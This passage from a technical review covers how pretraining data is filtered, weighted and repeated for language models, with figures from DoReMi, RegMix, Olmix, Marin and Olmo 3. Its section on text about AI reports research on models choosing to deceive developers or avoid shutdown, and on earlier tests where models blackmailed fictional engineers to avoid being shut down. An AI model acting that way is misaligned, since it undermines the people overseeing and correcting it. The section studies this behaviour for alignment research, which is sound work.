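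This matters more as assistants search the web for themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, raises the same concern. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the documents could read them without the model, which limits the danger the model adds. This argument seems less convincing when a capable model can combine many papers and explain them to a novice.

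A company that controls access to its model could make use of the same weakness. It could filter sensitive biology out of the training data, then let only approved researchers connect the model to a database of that information. Anthropic has studied another option, described in June 2026, which confines such knowledge to modules within the model that the developer can switch on or off.

### Toxic text

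The evidence for removing toxic language is weaker. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested filters of different strictness on the Pile, an older open corpus. A filter that kept 90.8% of the data reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 18.1%, but also reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity by 1.0%. Though small, this loss suggests that a model learns to recognise abuse partly by reading it.

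Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can make some toxic text worth keeping. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. One of them, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from a test called ToxiGen:

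| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request in the prompt to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the 4chan posts made the model more toxic when it was left untreated, but less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering damaged the models' general language ability, so the most useful comparison is between weak steering with 4chan text and strong steering without it. In that comparison, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic and predicted ordinary text better. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of this kind of model. This fits their view that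 the model had formed a more distinct concept of toxicity, which steering could target with fewer side effects.

The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% and then shrank. The models were small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, so a commercial developer can learn little from the percentage. A developer who skips the later treatment would just get a more toxic model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings with their own. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts, but it needs no special knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request. They tested this on another group's 1.7-billion-parameter models and found that filtering out toxic and harmful text made the models only slightly more resistant to further training, and made them more vulnerable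 to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced unsafe pictures after filters removed every training image that any of several judges found suspicious. When the team trained on real images instead of synthetic ones, 23.1% of outputs were unsafe. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised that rate. Filtering didn't noticeably harm picture quality, so it may still be worth doing, but it can't be the only safeguard.

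### Text about AI itself

Web pages also contain a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research on how models might deceive their developers. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might pick up expectations about its own behaviour from such text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

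For one model, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, which cost 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept all the web text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The "misaligned" action was one that an AI with goals of its own might find useful, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in the other:

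| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. It also worked on situations that the documents didn't cover, which suggests the model hadn't merely memorised answers. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text is little evidence of strong malign tendencies. Choosing between two written options is also very different from what an AI agent does over hours of work.

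The effect persisted after standard post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. This result is similar to what Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts, and it is a reason to doubt that deleting every story about evil AI would be wise.

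The losses were modest but uneven. Removing AI discussion lowered the average on seven ability tests from 49% to 48%. Adding good examples throughout training lowered it to 45%, and scores on one set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* starts from the same hypothesis. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and sees extra training on stories of ethical AI as the best remedy. This is a developer's explanation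 of its own model's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the pretraining text.

The forecasting group behind the AI Futures blog expects pretraining to influence a model's alignment much less than post-training does. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining text can persist through post-training, but their post-training was simple and omitted the long reinforcement learning that frontier models now go through. The good examples in their pretraining data also didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when later training rewarded bad behaviour in one narrow area. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied that kind of spread in small models trained on artificial tasks. The share of misaligned examples in pretraining made little difference when the task was easy, but when it was hard, a larger share made the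 later misalignment spread further.

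## How are the sampling weights of sources set?

Once the filters have run, developers have to decide how often to draw from each group of pages that remains. Early teams mostly relied on judgement. OpenAI gave a clear example in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which lists the five sources it used to train GPT-3. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so the number of epochs for each source should be

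> epochs = sampling weight × 300 billion / tokens in the source

| Source | Tokens | Sampling weight | Epochs in OpenAI's table | Epochs implied by the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

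WebText2, a larger version of the WebText collection of pages linked from Reddit, made up less than 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the training text. At these weights, training drew each WebText2 token about 7.9 times as often as each Common Crawl token, since (22/19) / (60/410) ≈ 7.9.

OpenAI's epoch counts give a lower ratio, 2.9 / 0.44, or 6.6, because they don't quite match the weights. The weights add up to 101%, probably because of rounding. Rounding can also explain the mismatch for Wikipedia, but not for WebText2, where 2.9 epochs would correspond to a weight of about 18%.

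OpenAI said it sampled datasets it viewed as higher quality more often, and accepted a little overfitting in return. That didn't favour all books over web pages, since training drew on Books2, relative to its size, no more heavily than on Common Crawl.

### What counts as a source

GPT-3's sources were whole datasets. Researchers call a group of pages that share a sampling weight a domain, which can be a dataset, a website, or a category that a classifier assigns. The weights can't favour one page over another in the same domain. Because Common Crawl was a single source, no set of weights could favour the cyclist's guide over a spam page that had slipped through the filter.

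| Grouping | A difference the weights can express | A difference they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Wikipedia over Common Crawl | One crawled page over another |
| Website | One publisher over another | A publisher's careful articles over its careless ones |
| Topic | Hobbies over fashion | Hobby tutorials over hobby forums |
| Topic and format | Hobby tutorials over hobby forums | Good hobby tutorials over bad ones |
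| Topic and quality score | High-scoring hobby pages over low-scoring ones | Accurate pages over inaccurate ones with the same score |

There are far too many websites to group pages by site. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 domain names with more than 1,000 documents each in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, and another 14.7 million with fewer.

Their alternative, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The team drafted the categories, had a large language model label sample pages, and revised the definitions where the model's labels were uncertain. They then trained small classifiers on the large model's labels to label the whole corpus. The cyclist's page would probably count as "Home & Hobbies" by topic and "Tutorial" by format.

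Combining the 24 topics with the 24 formats gives 576 groups, which Wettig and colleagues considered too many to search reliably for the best weights. They found the best weights for topics and formats separately, then multiplied them. If hobbies got 5% and tutorials 10% (invented figures), hobby tutorials would get 0.5%. This method needs only 48 weights, but the developer can't give hobby tutorials more weight without also giving more to other hobby pages or other tutorials.

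*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites direct evidence that how text is grouped affects results. With the same method for setting weights and the same training budget, grouping by topic produced better models than grouping by source. The ideal grouping is still unclear. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether people and models divide text in the same way.

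### Simple rules and hand tuning

The simplest rules need no experiments. Proportional sampling gives each source a weight equal to its share of the available text, and uniform sampling gives every source the same weight. Temperature sampling covers the range between them:

> weight of source i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the source's share of the available text. With T = 1 the weights are proportional to these shares, and as T grows they approach equality. In a two-language corpus where one language supplies 1% of the text, T = 1.43 raises its weight to 3.9% and T = 3.33 raises it to 20%. At T = 3.33, training would sample each page in the smaller language about 25 times as often as a page in the larger one. Published multilingual models have used both values, according to Chen, Miao and colleagues. Another rule, UniMax, makes the weights as equal as it can without repeating any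 source more than a fixed number of times.

Some teams tune the weights by hand, using a few trial runs. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind did this for its model Gopher. The team fixed Wikipedia at 2%, enough for one full pass through it, and code from GitHub at 3%. It then tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95%, compared the losses on four bodies of text, and picked a split of 50% from its own web collection, 30% books, 10% news and 10% C4. For *GLaM* (2021), Google similarly tested each component in a smaller model, and it limited the weights of small sources such as Wikipedia so that training wouldn't repeat them too often.

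Seven trials cover very little of the possible range, but many developers still adjust mixtures by hand or copy earlier ones without a clear reason, according to *Olmix* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI.

### DoReMi: more weight where there is more to learn

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) replaced the human choice of weights with an algorithm that needs no benchmark. They first trained a small reference model using the dataset's existing sampling weights, then trained a second small model, the proxy, and tracked its excess loss on each source. Rho-1 later applied the same measure to single tokens.

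The proxy's training solves a minimax problem:

> find the parameters θ that minimise [ the largest value, over all weights w, of Σ wᵢ × excess lossᵢ(θ) ]

The value is largest when all the weight is on the source with the highest excess loss, so the proxy has to improve on its worst source. In practice, the weights change gradually. At each step, the program multiplies each source's weight by e raised to its excess loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

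If three sources start with a weight of one third each and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, their multipliers are 1.65, 1.22 and 1, so their new weights are 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%. As the proxy gets better at the first source, its excess loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. The program also mixes in a small uniform share, which keeps any weight from reaching zero. DoReMi averages the weights over the run, and developers use the averages to train the large model.

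Xie and colleagues used models of 280 million parameters to set the weights for the 22 sources of the Pile. The weight of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher on five tests than one trained with the old weights, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computing power needed to train the large model.

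The model predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those it had seen less of. Wikipedia's weight fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, yet the model also did better on questions drawn from it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most predictable and least predictable sources need few examples, and that learning from the sources in between carries over to the rest.

DoReMi's weights also depend on the proxy. When Xie and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter proxy, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText2 instead of the general web pages, and the large model improved less. *DoGE* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports a similar problem on another corpus, where DoReMi gave Common Crawl 27% of the weight with a 60-million-parameter proxy and 38% with an 82-million-parameter one. Several quite different mixtures may be about equally good, in which case a source's weight is a poor measure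 of its value.

### Regression on many small models

Many newer searches, including the Olmo team's, compare many proxies trained on different mixtures. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The formula can score a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds. The team trained a larger model on the average of the 100 best-scoring mixtures. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this is a standard problem in statistics, where researchers test a limited number of blends and predict the results of the rest.

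A small invented example shows the steps. A developer has 90 billion tokens of web pages, 5 billion of reference works and 5 billion of code, and plans to train on 100 billion tokens. Three proxies, each trained on a single source, have these losses on two benchmarks:

| Proxy trained on | Loss on general questions | Loss on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1 | 4 |
| Reference works | 2 | 4 |
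| Code | 4 | 1 |

One widely used formula is log-linear:

> predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃)

The p's are the sampling weights, and the developer fits c and the a's separately for each benchmark. To keep the arithmetic short, let c be zero. Each a is then the logarithm of a loss in the table, and the formula becomes

> general questions: 1^web × 2^reference × 4^code
>
> coding: 4^web × 4^reference × 1^code

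where "web", "reference" and "code" stand for the three weights. The developer can now compare mixtures without training on them:

| Web / reference / code | Predicted loss, general questions | Predicted loss, coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% (proportional) | 1.11 | 3.73 | 2.42 |
| A third each | 2.00 | 2.52 | 2.26 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% / 0% / 20% | 1.32 | 3.03 | 2.18 |

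Half web pages and half code gives the lowest average of any mixture. Reference works get no weight because they are no better than web pages on either benchmark. However, filling half of the 100 billion training tokens with code takes ten epochs of the available code. If the developer allows at most four epochs, code can't exceed 20%, and the mixture in the last row becomes the best choice. If the developer drops the coding benchmark, the best mixture is web pages alone.

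The shape of the formula also matters, because a straight-line formula would predict an average of 2.5 for every blend of web pages and code and miss the benefit of combining them. In real searches, the proxies train on mixtures, and there are more runs than unknowns, so some of the noise averages out.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the weights by training 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens each:

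| Method | Average score on 14 benchmarks | Compute used to find the weights (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's hand-set weights | 45.1% | None |
| DoReMi | 46.8% | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| General web pages only | 46.8% | None |
| RegMix | 47.3% | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

RegMix got the best average score with about a tenth of the compute DoReMi used. But training only on the Pile's web pages came within half a point of that score and needed no search for weights. The comparison may be unfair to DoReMi, because RegMix rescaled DoReMi's published weights for 22 sources to fit the 17 that were still available.

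The mixture can still greatly affect a single ability. Among 64 models of this size with different mixtures, scores on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. A model's loss on general web pages predicted its benchmark scores better than its loss on Wikipedia, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues had expected to be the best predictor.

They also tried the method on 100 individual websites, including Wikipedia and TechCrunch. After 1,000 runs, the regression ranked untried mixtures in nearly the right order. Developers can therefore set weights for particular websites, but only a small number of them.

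### The benchmark decides which topics gain

Wettig and colleagues used the same approach to weight their topics and formats, with 512 proxies for each grouping, and showed how much the weights depend on the target. When the target was a low loss on MMLU, the knowledge test, the regression gave more weight to science and technology, history and health, along with academic writing and question-and-answer forums. When it was HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, the regression gave more weight to home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials. The cyclist's page would gain weight with HellaSwag as the target and probably lose weight with MMLU.

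The team then aimed for both tests at once and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens:

| Choice of data | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cleaned web pages, no further selection | 51.6% |
| Weighted by topic | 53.7% |
| Weighted by format | 53.4% |
| Weighted by topic and format | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality filter | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, weighted by topic and format | 56.2% |

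Weighting did about as well as a strong quality filter, and the two worked better together. Part of the reason seems to be that a quality filter also changes the mixture. When Wettig and colleagues copied the topic and format proportions that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces, without using its scores to choose individual pages, they kept up to 84% of its benefit. A developer who uses that filter is therefore also setting topic weights, perhaps without meaning to.

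### Olmix: updating a mixture when the data change

The Allen Institute's Olmo team kept adding, removing, splitting and revising datasets during development, so it needed a search for sampling weights that it could repeat. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method the team developed for Olmo 3 in *Olmix*. They first tested the choices that earlier researchers had made without much explanation.

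Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in much the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of at least 0.89. For proxies with 1 million parameters the correlation was 0.73. (RegMix's proxies nominally had 1 million parameters, but its public code builds models closer to 15 million.) The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of groups, and the team recommends at least

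> runs = 3 × (number of groups + 1)

The rule gives 75 runs for 24 topics. If it held far beyond the 6 to 24 groups tested, weighting each of the 18,500 larger websites separately would take about 55,500 runs.

Olmix fits a separate log-linear formula for each of 52 benchmark tasks and minimises the average predicted loss. Because a search over millions of mixtures tends to pick one whose loss the formulas underestimate, Olmix adds a penalty for moving away from proportional weights. With the penalty, the predicted loss was higher but the larger model's actual loss was lower.

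Olmix also limits repetition, usually to four epochs. Relaxing this limit changed the mixture considerably, raising the weight of software development pages and lowering that of literature. Chen, Murray and colleagues infer that literature had received much of its weight because there weren't enough of the more useful pages.

Olmix keeps as much of the old mixture as possible when updating it. In the paper's example, a team adds a fourth source to three with weights of 25%, 25% and 50%. The team treats the original three as a single block and runs proxies only to decide how to divide training between the block and the new source, so the search involves two groups instead of four. If the block gets 40% and the new source gets 60%, the original sources get 10%, 10% and 20%. The team can use the same method after removing, splitting or revising a dataset.

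Keeping the old ratios works less well when an old source and a new one help with the same tasks. If the team adds a collection of code, it may need fewer web pages about software, but fixed ratios among the web topics would prevent that adjustment. With partial reuse, the team therefore also recalculates the weight of the software pages and keeps the other ratios unchanged.

Chen, Murray and colleagues simulated five updates, starting with 24 web topics and ending with 64 groups:

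| Strategy | Proxy runs, all updates | Improvement over proportional weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search again from scratch | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Partial reuse | 272 | 12.0% |

The 12% improvement is in a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss on correct benchmark answers, not in the number of questions it gets right. A search from scratch that used about as few runs as the reuse strategies improved this loss by 10.8%. The model trained on the best reused mixture reached the proportional model's final loss in about a third of the training steps.

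Such savings matter less when the final model is larger. Training a 30-million-parameter proxy 832 times, on 3 billion tokens each time, takes about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the standard estimate of 6 × tokens × parameters. That is three quarters of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter test model, but only about 0.04% of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

### Marin: 200 groups and 1,000 runs

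Marin, the open project that sorts text by topic and quality, is a more recent example on a larger scale. For an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, Marin mostly reused the mixture from its 8-billion-parameter model. It now works out its weights from experiments, as Held described in September 2026.

The team began with 152 open datasets, which contained 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. A few large datasets supplied most of the text. Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.33 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. The team then removed another 13.66 billion tokens in documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark.

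Software grouped the remaining documents into 40 topics by similarity of meaning, without a prepared list of categories. A quality classifier then placed each document in one of five bands, using separate cut-offs for different kinds of content, such as code, prose and mathematics. This produced 200 buckets. Marin's team trained just over 1,000 small models with different bucket weights, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weights, and used it to guide the choice of the final mixture. They trained about five models per bucket, well more than Olmix's rule would require, although Marin had over three times as many groups to weight as Olmix had at the end of its simulation.

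Even 200 buckets are coarse. After deduplication, the average bucket held about 80 million documents.

Marin has published its code, its list of sources and the data from its proxy runs, so another group could fit its own regression and see how prioritizing different benchmarks would change the weights, without doing 1,000 new runs.

### Where the searches can go wrong

All these methods use small, short training runs to choose a mixture for a much larger model. Xu and colleagues note that the formula must be accurate for mixtures that no small model was trained on, and the result must hold at full scale, but neither is guaranteed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures stayed stable across the sizes they tested, but another method, AutoScale, is based on the assumption that the best mixture changes with the length of training.

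There is a plausible reason for such a change. Chen, Miao and colleagues explain that code and mathematics are relatively predictable, so models learn a lot from them early on. The benefit of more such text then shrinks, and varied web pages may become more valuable. AutoScale describes this with a separate curve for each source. A simplified version with two sources is

> total loss = (code share × N)^(−1) + (web share × N)^(−0.5)

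where N is the training budget and the exponents, invented here, make the loss on code fall faster. With N = 1, the lowest total comes from about 65% code. With N = 100 it comes from about 33%. A developer who ran only the short experiment would choose roughly twice as much code as the long run needs.

The search can also go wrong if the validation text covers only a few kinds of use. The best mixture for that text may then serve other users badly, and a more accurate regression won't correct the mistake. Chen, Miao and colleagues count unrepresentative validation sets among the main reasons why mixtures transfer poorly from one project to another. Differences in how projects define their groups, what they aim for and how they build their models also make transfer harder.

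The reported gains are hard to compare. DoReMi's 6.5 points, RegMix's 2.2 points over hand-set weights and Olmix's 12.2% come from different corpora, model sizes and measures. Researchers also report the work each method takes in different units, such as tokens, FLOPs or hours, and don't always say how much of it another developer would have to repeat.

Newer methods mainly reduce the compute needed to search for sampling weights. *FastMix* (2026) reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) trains models on different datasets and uses weighted averages of their parameters in place of a separate training run for each candidate mixture. Related work suggests that these averages are a good substitute only while the models stay close to their common starting point.

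Other methods let the weights change during training. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), classes these online methods separately from those that fix the mixture in advance. *RegMix-D* (2026) records how each proxy's loss changes during training and uses this either to plan a changing mixture or to adjust the mixture during the final run. With 128 proxies, it did better than RegMix with 512.

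Chen, Miao and colleagues still expect many teams to start with proportional or uniform weights. Searches usually find better weights, but the simple rules take almost no compute and behave predictably when a team changes its data or model.

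## Does it matter how often and how late a page is seen?

How many times a model reads a page depends on its source's sampling weight, the length of training and the amount of text in the source. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation that gave GPT-3's epoch counts:

> passes = sampling weight × training tokens / tokens in the source

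Applied to the figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3's main pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, it produces these averages:

| Source | Tokens available | Sampling weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
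| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The maths pages have a small weight, but the model trains on each of them about eight times as often as on the average general web page. To give them a weight of 20%, the team would have had to repeat them 35 times. The team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, so the maths pages' weight could not exceed about 4%, however useful they were.

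### Four passes or twenty?

The usual limit of four passes comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), which studied training in which all the text repeats. According to Sedova and colleagues, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four passes, worthwhile gains continued until about 16, and all gains ended at around 40.

A formula from that work describes the declining value of repetition. If a source has S tokens and the model reads it r times, the source is worth about as much as this many fresh tokens:

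> S × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))]

The constant c comes from fitting the formula to experiments. With c = 15, chosen here for illustration, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. For 16 passes the figure is 10.5 times, and for 40 it is 14.9. With this value of c, it can't exceed 16, however often the text is repeated.

In most real mixtures, only the small sources repeat, and the large ones keep supplying fresh text. Sedova and colleagues tested this case in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German text with English text that never ran out, and measured the loss on new German text. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight for the German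 text was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model, which trained on about five times as many tokens.

These are the best numbers for predicting German. The test doesn't measure any harm to the model's English, so a developer who cares about both languages might well stop sooner.

There is no single safe limit on repetition, because the best number of passes can change with model size. Larger models overfit the repeated text earlier, though they still reached a lower loss than small ones. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that this can change which of two repetition counts works better. They made a small specialist collection 80% of the training text, so every extra pass also lengthened training. On one collection of mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with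 16 passes than with eight. A 520-million-parameter model did better with eight, although that meant training on half as many tokens. Its loss was about 0.5 lower with eight passes, and the difference was in the same direction in all 12 paired runs. They also cite a study in which the best number of passes rose slightly with model size, but there the larger models trained on proportionally more tokens.

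A developer who is short of good text can also loosen the quality filter, because a page just below the cut-off can help more than another copy of a page above it. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web corpus, as ranked by a quality classifier, with larger and lower-scoring selections. They trained models on each selection mixed with the rest of the corpus, then tested them on the text that had defined "good" for the classifier. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%. The top 5% did better than the top 10% until about 5 billion tokens, when repeating the smaller selection began to help less.

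### Why short trials recommend too much of a small source

Repetition also distorts the results of the small experiments that developers use to set sampling weights. A short trial might include a small source once or twice, while the full run, with the same weights, repeats it dozens of times. Developers then can't see from the trial that further repeats of the source will stop helping the model.

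Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error. They mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web pages, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on new articles of the same kind. The full run was 3.74 billion tokens long. For a model with 757 million parameters, the best share depended heavily on the length of the trial:

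| Training tokens | Best WikiText share, all of WikiText available | Passes over WikiText | Best share, WikiText cut in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 90% | 1.8 | 10% |
| 468 million | 60% | 2.4 | 10% |
| 935 million | 35% | 2.8 | 10% |
| 1.87 billion | 25% | 4.0 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | – |

A developer who ran only the shortest trial would choose 90% WikiText, which is 75 percentage points above the best share for the full run, 15%. At 90%, the full run would make about 29 passes over WikiText instead of 4.8.

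The remedy is to shrink the source along with the training run. If the trial uses a sixteenth of the tokens, it also uses only a sixteenth of WikiText, so both sixteenths cancel in the formula for passes:

> weight × (tokens / 16) / (source size / 16) = weight × tokens / source size

At every candidate weight, pages now repeat as often in the trial as they would in the full run. In the shortest trial, the best WikiText share was 10%, which reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.05. (One of the paper's appendix tables puts the best share in the full run at 20%, which would make the errors 0.70 and 0.10.) The Chinese company MiniMax had already shrunk its data this way to choose a mixture for its MiniMax-01 model, but it had not isolated the effect of repetition.

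The improvement is largest when a developer can run trials of only one length. With trials of two lengths, the ordinary method could fit a line to the results and extend it to the full run, which reduced its error to 0.028. The two lengths together used 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for the single matched trial. Matching failed for a model with 30 million parameters, raising the error from 0.25 to 0.55. That model needed about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and the sixteenth of the articles used in the matched trial was too little text for it to learn from.

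Zhou and colleagues tested models of up to 1.17 billion parameters and judged them only by their loss on the small, high-quality sources, so the best shares could differ for a general-purpose model. The underlying problem is probably common, though, since they know of no published method for predicting mixtures that accounts for how often each source is repeated. Olmo 3's proxy models each trained on 3 billion tokens, fewer than Wikipedia alone supplies. If the proxies drew on the full pool, even one trained entirely on Wikipedia would not have repeated a page, so the proxy regression could not measure the effect of repetition and the team had to rely on a separate cap to limit it.

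### A different mixture for the last stretch

Mid-training changes the data mixture while the learning rate falls towards zero, which makes each update smaller. Smaller updates could give late text less influence, but there is also less training afterwards to overwrite what the model learns from it. Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical account that compares the loss to a river valley. With a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the valley's sides as they move downstream, and as the rate falls they settle towards the bottom.

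Olmo 3's mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens was very different from its main one:

| Kind of text | Main pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Maths (including arXiv papers) | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers | – | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | – | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | – | 6.1% |

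Most of the web pages came from the top tenth by quality score. About one in 50 pages in that group was included in the mix, so the cyclist's page would probably have been left out even with an excellent score. Another 5% of the mix came from a special crawl that started from lists of websites the team chose by hand because it considered them valuable, although the quality classifier then rejected 97% of what the crawler collected.

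The team targeted some of the maths text directly at MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It had a model write 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 MATH practice problems. Small collections like this can have a large weight in mid-training without much repetition, because the stage is short. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that, for the earlier OLMo 2 models, the team used a collection of 10.7 billion maths tokens once in a mix of 50 billion tokens, twice in one of 100 billion and four times in one of 300 billion.

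To choose the sources, the team used "microanneals", a method it had introduced in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). In a typical microanneal, the team continues training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion from the web, then compares it with a copy trained on 10 billion web tokens. The quiz questions made from Reddit threads raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered the GSM8K maths score from 22.4% to 21.2%. The team ran 80 such tests on maths sources alone, then tried the promising sources together in full-length mid-training runs.

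Two deliberately lopsided mixtures show how much this stage can change:

| Mid-training mixture | Maths | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maths, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No question-answering or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

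The maths score more than doubles from the first mixture to the second, although mid-training accounts for less than 2% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. The final mixture accepts somewhat lower maths and code scores to keep the others high. Ettinger and colleagues call this a healthy balance, but a company selling a coding tool could reasonably prefer the second mixture.

### Does late text count for more?

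The lopsided mixtures differ in content as well as timing, so they can't show whether the same text would have had less effect earlier in training. Order clearly matters for exact recall. In *Hubble* (2025), an experiment with planted passages, models remembered passages seen late in training better than those seen early. Recall of passages that appeared 256 times rose while the copies were appearing, then declined after they stopped. The Olmo team relied on similar findings when it focused on removing benchmark questions from the late stages, where memorisation seems to be strongest.

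Late text can also affect the form of a model's answers. In one microanneal, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on conversations with special markers around each message. The model had never seen these markers in pretraining, and it began putting them into its test answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%.

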